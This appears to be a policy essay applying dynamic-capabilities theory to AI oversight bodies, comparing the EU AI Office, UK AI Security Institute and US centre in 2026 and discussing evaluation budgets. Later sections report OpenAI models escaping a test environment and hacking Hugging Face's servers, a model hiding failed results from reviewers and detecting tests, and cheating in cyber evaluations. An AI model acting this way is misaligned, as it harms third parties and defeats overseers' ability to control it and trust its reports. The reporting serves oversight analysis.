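# Building the capacity of AI regulators to keep pace with AI

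## What dynamic capabilities are and how the idea applies to regulators

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, supervises or regulates artificial intelligence (AI). Some can fine a company or order it to change a product, while others have no legal powers and can only test and advise. All of them deal with a technology that changes faster than the law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In early 2025, AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a human programmer under ten minutes. A year later they could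 reliably complete some that take about half an hour, and newer models can complete considerably longer ones.

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a capability and a regulator's response taking effect. It arises when laws arrive late, and also when they become outdated while still in force. For instance, some governance schemes set thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to decide which developers must meet extra requirements. Developers have since found that a trained model performs better if it calculates for longer before it answers, a technique known as inference-time scaling. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken the thresholds, because a model can now gain ability without more training, so an unchanged rule that developers still obey may sort models less well than it did when officials chose it.

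Acting early also carries risks. The same source describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before it has enough evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The risk of acting early depends on how hard a measure is to undo. An agency that can revise its own requirements in a few months risks less than one that has to go back to parliament each time. The ability to change is therefore useful even before anyone knows which rule is right. Management researchers have studied this ability in companies since the 1990s, calling it "dynamic capabilities".

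### Routines, and routines for changing them

The basic unit of the theory is the routine, a repeated, learned way of doing something in an organisation, such as hiring or reviewing an application. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the term this importance in 1982. In the passage that *Dynamic Capabilities of the Public Sector* (Kattel, 2022) takes as a starting point, they count everything from the technical steps of production to policies on research and investment as routines, and they compare routines to genes. Like genes, routines persist and are heritable, in that a firm's new plant works much like its old one. They are also subject to selection, because firms with better-suited routines grow and make up more of their industry.

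A firm can have excellent routines and still fail when its surroundings change. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management*, the founding article of the field, Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997) started from companies such as IBM, Texas Instruments and Philips, which had accumulated valuable technology and often guarded it aggressively, but frequently found that this was not enough to keep them ahead. The firms that won responded in time and could redeploy the skills they had. The article defines dynamic capabilities as a firm's "ability to integrate, build, and reconfigure internal and external competences to address rapidly ...". Competences are the distinctive things that groups of people in a firm can do with its particular assets, such as making products very small or fitting complex systems together. External competences are the skills of partners, which for a regulator might be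 a university laboratory or a sister agency abroad.

Ten years later Teece (2007) divided the ability into sensing, seizing and reconfiguring, which is now usually called transforming. Sensing is noticing and interpreting change early. Seizing is deciding and acting on what an organisation has sensed. Transforming is rebuilding staff, structure and tools so that the organisation fits the new situation. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Related Paradigms*, a 2025 restatement, Teece describes the three as groups of activities that should run side by side and more or less continuously, rather than as successive stages. An organisation can be good at one and bad at another. Xerox's research unit developed much of what later became standard in personal computers, such as a screen with windows and icons, but the company never turned this work into a competitive business. A regulator would have a similar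 problem if it had a first-rate testing laboratory but never changed a rule in response to the findings.

Dynamic capabilities build on ordinary capabilities, which are the ability to carry out present tasks well with present routines. Teece stresses that the purpose of ordinary capabilities is technical efficiency at a fixed set of tasks, whether or not those tasks are still the right ones. In 1921 Ford sold more than half of all the cars in the United States, relying on one model that it had optimised for cost. By 1927 General Motors, with a different car for each price, had overtaken Ford, even though Ford had become no worse at making the Model T.

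Suppose a regulator must review a safety file before a developer releases an AI model. Its ordinary capability is to review the file well: check that it is complete, test its claims, hold every developer to the same standard, and meet the deadline. Suppose the file must state the model's training compute, which reviewers use to decide how closely to look. They could do all this without a mistake for years while the compute figure became less and less useful for that decision. Dynamic capability is the ability to change what the file must contain. A staff member is assigned to check whether the file still covers what matters (sensing). Someone with the authority to change the requirements replaces the compute figure with results from structured tests of the model (seizing). The agency then hires people who can interpret those results or retrains its staff to do so (transforming).

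An organisation must also be able to change again when its new form becomes outdated, and scholars disagree about whether this ability lies in routines or in managers' judgement. Winter held that dynamic capabilities are learned and at least partly repetitive behaviour, and remarked that "Brilliant improvisation is not a routine." Kathleen Eisenhardt and Jeffrey Martin took a similar view and equated them with simple rules. Teece objects that many strategic decisions are rare and unlike one another, and so depend on the judgement of enterprising managers. If dynamic capabilities were only routines, rivals could copy them, and they would no longer explain why one company does better than another. Winter has since called the disagreement one of emphasis.

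The case for relying on routines looks stronger for a regulator than for a firm. The theory relies on a manager whom nobody can copy because it is meant to explain how a company beats its rivals. A regulator has no rivals to beat, and it is better if agencies in other countries do copy its methods. A regulator also loses any capability that depends on one director when that director leaves. But part of Teece's point still applies, because even if a routine has staff consider a question every quarter, somebody has to judge whether the answer calls for a new rule.

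Dynamic capabilities take money, time and attention to build and maintain, and Teece grants that not every environment requires strong ones. An office that certifies shop scales, for example, can probably do without them. The case for them rests on deep uncertainty and rapid technical change, both of which are pronounced in AI.

### What changes when the organisation is a public agency

In Nelson and Winter's account, the market rewards good routines and weeds out bad ones, but regulators face no such pressure. An agency with outdated routines keeps its budget and its legal monopoly, and the firms it supervises cannot apply to a better-run competitor. Firms can sometimes move to another country, but Bengio and colleagues mention this as a way of avoiding stricter rules, so any selection it produces favours lenient agencies over capable ones. Kattel, who works on public administration at University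 College London, concludes that political and policy changes replace market pressure as the force behind learning in the public sector. If so, we should expect agencies to renew their routines in bursts, after a scandal or an election, and for reasons that may have little to do with how well they were doing their work.

Elections can also undo the changes they started. In *Dynamic capabilities in public sector*, a review of the research, Loureiro, Ferreira and Simões (2021) say that rapid political cycles make it more complex for public bodies to respond to their surroundings. A company's board may replace its chief executive to change direction, but a minister may replace an agency's head for unrelated reasons. The new head may then drop a half-finished reform because it belonged to the last government.

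Regulators also have less freedom than firms to change what they do. A firm can abandon a product or move into a neighbouring business, but a regulator's duties come from statute. It can neither drop a duty that has lost its purpose nor take on another because a new technology seems to need it. How much this limits a regulator depends on how well the technology fits the law. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026) compares how American regulators dealt with two new technologies, gene therapies and self-driving vehicles. Gene therapies fitted readily into the procedure the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already used to examine experimental drugs, so the agency could take them on within its existing powers. Self-driving vehicles did not fit, because American law treats the driver separately from the vehicle and the road. A federal agency sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license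 drivers. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, and no single agency could change how the law divides them. Two regulators with equally good staff and equally good habits of learning may therefore adapt at very different speeds, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to capability.

The same study found that public agencies build expertise in some of the same ways as companies. But the agencies also spent their own resources on raising expertise outside the agency, by bringing people together ("convening") and helping others get started ("seeding"). Companies would seldom do this, because they keep their know-how from rivals. It makes sense for a regulator, which gains if the developers, laboratories and universities around it understand the technology better. The theory of the firm may underrate what a public body can do in this respect.

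Piening (2013), in *Dynamic Capabilities in Public Organizations*, found that research on public management had still paid little attention to dynamic capabilities. The paper defines them as "bundles of interrelated routines" that let an organisation, within limits set by its past, "renew its operational capabilities in pursuit of improved performance". This definition is useful for thinking about regulators because it focuses on routines, which an outsider can look for, and because it treats improved performance only as an aim. An agency could therefore have dynamic capabilities by this definition and still perform badly.

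Kattel also describes dynamic capabilities as routines, but divides them into three different types for the public sector. Sense-making routines gather and assess information about the outside world and the organisation's own performance. Connecting routines build the networks and coalitions that give a new solution the legitimacy it needs. Shaping routines set a new direction, find resources for it and make it part of the organisation's long-term habits. Sense-making is close to sensing, and shaping covers much of seizing and transforming. Connecting is the main addition. A company's management can often act on its own decision once it has the money, whereas an agency that changes its demands on industry needs ministers, courts, other agencies and at least some of the firms to accept that it had the right to do so. Kattel also insists that experiments must feed into lasting routines, which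 requires a way to turn a successful pilot into permanent posts and budgets.

The evidence behind this version comes from three organisations: the UK's Government Digital Service, the city government of Barcelona, and Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency. Vinnova supported about 3,000 projects in parallel, in separate units that had little contact and often conflicting goals. After a change of leadership in 2018, it appointed a designer to the new post of director of strategic design and developed its new food and transport programmes in workshops with up to 400 organisations. A new citizens' movement won Barcelona's 2015 election, and its city government created an executive post for technology in 2016 and a city data office in 2018. In all three organisations, political leaders backed the change, and the managers who led it came from outside the civil service to fill new posts.

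Kattel draws on 48 interviews, most about an hour long, held between December 2019 and October 2021 with leaders, middle managers and others who had driven the changes, and acknowledges that this gives mainly an internal viewpoint. Kattel chose the three cases, all in Western Europe, because other governments and scholars regarded them as especially dynamic. This design can show that such routines exist in public bodies, what they look like from inside and who set them up, but without failed cases for comparison it can't show that the routines produced the success. Plenty of governments have brought an outsider into a new post with a minister's support and achieved nothing, and three admired cases can't show how often that happens. Kattel asks for studies of cases that failed. Vinnova's new programmes were still at an early stage of implementation, so even calling that case a success is generous.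 None of the three organisations supervises an industry. They build digital services, run a city and fund innovation, and on the whole the people they deal with want what they offer, whereas a regulator often has to get its information from firms that have reasons to withhold it.

### The circularity objection

The main objection to the approach is that it tends to be circular. A company that has done well for decades in a changing industry is assumed to have dynamic capabilities, which are then used to explain why it did well. Kattel calls this a "somewhat tautological loop" and attributes it to how scholars measure these capabilities. A 2018 review of studies of private firms, by Ola Laaksonen and Mirva Peltoniemi, shows that most of them assess outputs and outcomes rather than the routines themselves. Research on state capacity has the same problem. An overview of more than 50 measures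 of it found preconditions such as recruitment on merit, outcomes such as corruption scores, and stand-ins such as the presence of post offices in the regions, but no measures of routines.

The circular reasoning appears in the writing of Teece, who founded the theory. Teece holds that dynamic capabilities are fundamentally about keeping a company suited to its environment, and that any company with a good average record over a very long period has done this "by definition". On the same pages, Teece allows for luck and warns that a long record does not prove that a particular company has strong dynamic capabilities. Teece also says that strong capabilities make good results more likely without guaranteeing them. That claim could be shown to be false, but only if someone measures the strength of the capabilities without looking at the results.

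Inferring dynamic capabilities from results is, if anything, an easier mistake to make with regulators than with companies. Suppose one agency issues guidance on AI agents three months after they come into wide use and another takes three years. An analyst who knows only this can't explain the difference by saying that the faster agency had stronger dynamic capabilities. That agency may already have had a suitable draft, a minister may have wanted an announcement, or the law there may not have required consultation. Companies report profits, but much of what a regulator achieves is preventing harm, which is hard to measure. Without a figure, people tend to rely on reputation and credit a well-regarded agency with capabilities that nobody has looked for.

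Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying the routine before looking at the result. They should first describe it in terms that a stranger could check: who does it, how often, what triggers it and which decision it informs. "Two engineers report every quarter on what new models can do, and the board must answer in writing" is specific enough to check, while "a culture of learning" is not. Researchers should then use documents from the time to establish that the routine was running before the change it is supposed to have helped with. Only then should they examine the outcome, such as the length of the regulatory lag. They should also examine agencies that had the routine but were still late, and agencies that were on time without it.

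Kattel offers a partial solution with a list of questions about routines rather than outcomes, such as whether an organisation deliberately supports different kinds of analysis, and whether it has practices that secure money and managers' attention for new initiatives. However, the questions come from the same three cases, so those cases cannot also be used to test them, and Kattel says that the empirical testing is still to be done. How to measure such routines is a separate problem. Naming the routines before looking at outcomes makes it possible to show that the theory is wrong, but it does not prove cause and effect, since an agency with good routines may also have more money or a more favourable statute.

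AI oversight bodies could build dynamic capabilities from practices that have already been proposed. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public institutions keep a standing function to monitor AI capabilities, set "if-then" triggers in advance, and review their arrangements every quarter or half-year. The proposal has not been tested empirically, and the reviews would transform little unless the reviewers could also move posts and money. With that power added, the proposal would turn the three capabilities into tasks that an outsider could check.

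| Capability | Task for an AI oversight body | A routine to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Notice new AI capabilities early and work out what risks they bring | Named staff track what models can do, including how long they can work unaided, and report on fixed dates |
| Seizing | Decide what to do, and change rules, guidance or enforcement in time | Under triggers agreed beforehand, a certain test result or pattern of incidents starts a review or brings in stricter controls |
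| Transforming | Rebuild staff, structure and tools to fit the new situation | A review every quarter or half-year can move posts, money and duties within the agency |

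## The AI oversight bodies of the EU, the UK and the US at the end of 2026

Monitoring, triggers and reviews require staff, money and, for some decisions, legal authority. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have each given the oversight of advanced AI models to a small public body, but the three bodies have very different resources and powers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces a law. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and advises ministers but cannot compel developers to cooperate. The American centre, part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models without legal powers, on a much smaller budget. None of the three existed before 2023, so they have little record to judge, and outsiders can mostly observe their resources rather than their routines. The size of an agency's staff limits how much change it could carry out, but is not enough to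 judge whether the agency can change.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as recruitment or policing. It had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots and agents. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

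The regulatory lag was three years and eight months, counted from the release of ChatGPT. One year of it was deliberate, because developers had duties from August 2025 that the Commission could not enforce until August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), Mätzler describes the Office's approach up to that point as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents GPAI developers, so this description gives the view of the regulated side.

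All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", to test them, assess and reduce risks that could spread across the Union, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

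Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission may demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

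These powers apply mainly once a model is on the market. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Office could act when OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that reported this. A stronger ladder of sanctions would not help, because the law may not cover the event at all.

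The responsible unit is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people a few days before the powers took effect. Two months later, the New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40, which may reflect a few new recruits or only rounding. An evaluation under Article 92 needs people who can design tests for a model that its own developer may not fully understand, and a unit of this size can probably run only a few at once. It can draw on the Scientific Panel and appointed experts, and the Office has named a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but internal staff still have to decide what to ask and judge the answers.

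The Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, so it has no separate budget. The New York Times found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. Fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation more widely, and key rules on high-risk uses had been delayed.

Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, politicians also have the final say over its work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has promised to keep enforcing the rules. But in late September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to step up regulation, given the harm it might do to Europe if other countries did not follow. They would decide whether to fine an American developer, and the engineers who tested the model could only supply the grounds for a fine.

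On 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving its new powers, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler, the requests show that it expected developers to have already worked out whether the rules covered their models, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them either to have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply, or to meet the Code's three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These could bring in information that developers would not volunteer, although it is too early to know how many people use them.

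In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That last question goes beyond compliance with existing duties, and the answers could inform later changes to the rules.

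All of this is still the lowest level of enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a developer used or what its tests found. I would argue that this second request matters more, because a regulator that cannot check a developer's answers has little basis for fining it.

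Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-moving field. He said this less than two months after the powers took effect, which is early to judge enforcement, but his point about working methods does not depend on the timing. There are some signs of new methods. In November the Office gave its Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society, an overview of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later, the AI Board, which brings together the member states, heard a similar overview. If the Office repeats these overviews on fixed dates and the Board has to respond to them, they will amount to a sensing routine. The Board's next meeting, in early March 2027,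 will be a first chance to see whether this is happening.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's science department. It tests the most advanced models, often before release, but no law requires developers to give it access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute's access depends on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation.

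In September 2026 that goodwill turned out to depend on the US government. Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but a delay of that length can take up much of the time between a model's completion and its release, and tests that start after release can't influence the decision to release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute cannot take privileged access for granted and should develop work that does not rely on it.

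The institute's strength is its technical staff of more than 100, over twice the EU safety unit's entire workforce. It has drawn leading specialists into government even though it pays less than private companies. Its yearly budget is roughly $80 million (£60 million), about eight times that of the American centre. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. This would double the institute's yearly budget if spent over two years, or increase it by half if spent over four.

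Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the institute. In September Jade Leung became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister announced the appointment jointly (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Cabinet Office is the department at the centre of British government, and its involvement suggests that the institute now has more influence than an ordinary directorate of the science department.

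The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to its parent department's annual report. Its testers were therefore finding real faults, but the count does not show how many of them the developers would have found on their own. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's freely available software for running evaluations. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

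The AI Security Institute can do some of its research without developers' permission. For example, it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber tasks. Recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives regulators a rough idea of how long a dangerous ability will remain behind a developer's access controls.

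On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had the institute publish the letter the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that developers are increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. The directors concluded that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain about this (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They said more firmly that they saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for substantially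 more capable systems.

The evidence in the letter came partly from the developers and partly from the institute's own tests. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 per cent of runs it suspected that it was being tested. It also missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 per cent when it could see the chain of thought, the written reasoning that accompanies a model's actions. These results matter for oversight because developers hope to use models to check other models. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete unaided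 had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. The strongest models released since then have improved faster still.

The government responded immediately. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, under which independent experts would check how developers manage risks. The government asked developers in Britain to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation, but they can decline both.

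This is a doubtful case of sensing leading to seizing, even though the letter, the hearing and the committee fell within two days. Burnham had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, a day before the date on the letter, and that same week a cyberattack, apparently carried out with the help of AI, had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The letter may have supplied grounds for a response that was already under way. The episode does show that the institute can get technical findings to the head of government, which is a large part of what Kattel calls connecting, though what happens next depends on ministers and the developers.

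### The US centre at the Commerce Department

The American centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

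Like its British counterpart, the centre depends on voluntary cooperation. Under Biden, the leading developers agreed to share details of their models and to follow government guidelines for tests. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the developers for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The centre also has no statute of its own, so an administration can rename or redirect it without asking Congress.

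ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes the centre as tiny and mentions departures. The centre receives $10 million a year, which even developers have found too little. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the centre hired a director who lost the job within days. The successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start, so the resignation may not have been caused by a quarrel. Arvind Raman, who runs the parent institute, took over as acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they still had not done so in early November, more than three months later. An acting director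 who also runs another agency is poorly placed to rebuild a staff or start a programme that will take years.

The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Without the reports, neither Congress nor a foreign regulator can easily see what the centre is finding or tell whether it is still doing good work.

Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise decisions on issues like cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

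The halt to publication is weak evidence for the critics' view, because it seems to have come before the new reporting line. But it makes their fear harder to test, since outsiders cannot compare what the staff found with what the White House chose to say. A larger budget or a permanent director would support the favourable reading, but neither had arrived by early November. Both readings could turn out to be right if the centre gains influence but loses independence. The arrangement's informality is a problem on either reading, because there may be no document that sets out what the White House can ask for or change.

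A bill in the House of Representatives would give the centre a basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money separately. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called the amount "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and proposed an amendment raising it to $100 million a year, slightly more than the British institute's present budget. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to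 endanger the bill.

Obernolte also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. A statute would protect the centre from being abolished by an administration that changed its mind, but this one could also fix the centre's size for six years at a level the bill's sponsor thinks too low. If AI developed faster than Congress expected, the centre would need Congress's permission to grow.

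### Powers and expertise

The EU's shortage of experts looks easier to fix than Britain's lack of powers. The Commission can hire more people without a new law, and in the meantime it can appoint outside experts and use Inspect. Burnham has also offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. The institute can get legal powers only if Parliament grants them.

Developers might, however, show the institute less if it had the legal power to fine them, and they may answer a formal request from Brussels with only what their lawyers think is the minimum. Even so, relying on developers' goodwill failed in September 2026, for reasons unrelated to how the institute treated them. A legal duty to give access before release would at least have forced developers to weigh the White House's request against British law.

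That episode also gives reason to doubt that the American centre is the weakest of the three. The White House interrupted Britain's access with a request rather than a law. If the centre's new reporting line gives it some of this influence, it could obtain more cooperation than its budget and legal position would suggest. But the influence would belong to the president, who could withdraw it or use it for other ends.

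| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal powers** | Can demand information and access, order measures and fine developers up to 3% of turnover | None; access by agreement | None; access by agreement |
| **Technical expertise** | About 36 to 40 people in the safety unit, plus outside advisers | More than 100 technical staff | Small team, with recent departures |
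| **Money** | Part of the Commission's budget | Roughly £60 million a year, plus an additional £120 million | $10 million a year |
| **Leadership** | Commissioners take the main decisions | Two directors, with a line to the Prime Minister | Acting director; informal line to the White House |
| **Record in 2026** | First information requests in August, further questions in November | Tests before release; public warning to the Prime Minister | No longer publishes its reports |

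## Finding out early what new AI systems can do

An oversight body's powers and staff are of little use if it learns of a new capability only after that capability has done harm. To learn sooner, the body can test models, demand information from developers, collect incident reports, listen to whistleblowers, place its own staff inside the companies, or review the whole field periodically. These channels rely on different people noticing different things, so one can work when another fails.

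### Testing before and after release

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. Testing a model before release can reveal such an ability before any customer can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

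AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do, which is more than a member of the public could get from them. The results also show how quickly a test becomes too easy. The current Astra models already solve Zero Energy every time, so it can't be used to measure how much better the next one is. AISI has to keep building harder ranges to measure further improvement.

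Pre-release tests miss any model that a developer does not hand over, as when Anthropic gave AISI no early access to Mythos 5.1. They can also miss behaviour that depends on where people use a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. A second attempt, with better models and oversight tools, went much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator that had tested it only in Anthropic's offices would have thought it fairly reliable.

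Testing after release can cover these uses, and no one needs permission to test open-weight models. It comes too late to influence the decision to release, but hospitals or banks can still learn from it what attackers will soon be able to do. The lag between closed and open models gives only a rough forecast. AISI warned that the recent gap of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability.

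### Why a test can understate a model

An AI agent works by producing text, which developers count in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The more tokens a tester allows, the longer the agent can explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. Many evaluations stop the agent at a fixed token limit and record a failure if it has not finished. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular found that such limits lead testers to underestimate newer models more than older ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a fuller briefing published on 3 July, gives the size of the effect.

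A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute job to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve around 8 per cent of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million.

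The token limit therefore distorts the time horizon, the figure that policymakers quote most. AISI defines the horizon here as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

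The smaller budget also makes progress look slower. AISI had used it to estimate that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper, so the doubling time is more than a third shorter.

Extra compute does not help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code it has written. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

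For a regulator, this matters most when a test result is meant to trigger a decision. Suppose a rule requires a review once a model can do eight hours of expert hacking work. The strongest models in AISI's study would trigger the review only if tested on the larger budget. A rule that sets a threshold score therefore has to set the test budget too. Someone must then pay for the tokens, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlights AISI's remark that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, but has not yet shown how well they work.

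Other choices by the tester also affect the result. OpenAI trains its Astra model to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses during a test of ability, it may be unable to do the task or only unwilling. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The company would rather overstate the model's ability than miss it. Another developer could count refusals as failures and publish a more reassuring score for an equally capable model. Cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations, may also make a model look better at a task than it is.

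### Incident reports and the Hugging Face breach

A regulator's tests cannot show what a model did in its developer's own laboratory. The AI Office can demand this information, as it first did in August 2026, but the developer can answer only the questions the Office thinks to ask, and only with what it knows. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not know what a model had done in its own laboratory.

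In July, during tests of their hacking skills, two OpenAI models got out of the environment meant to contain them and entered Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they did this while trying to complete the tests.

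OpenAI had earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes what came next. OpenAI wrote to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July it discovered that agents had broken into its own infrastructure. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI only then realised that the attackers were its own models. It told the public on 21 July (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*,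 2026).

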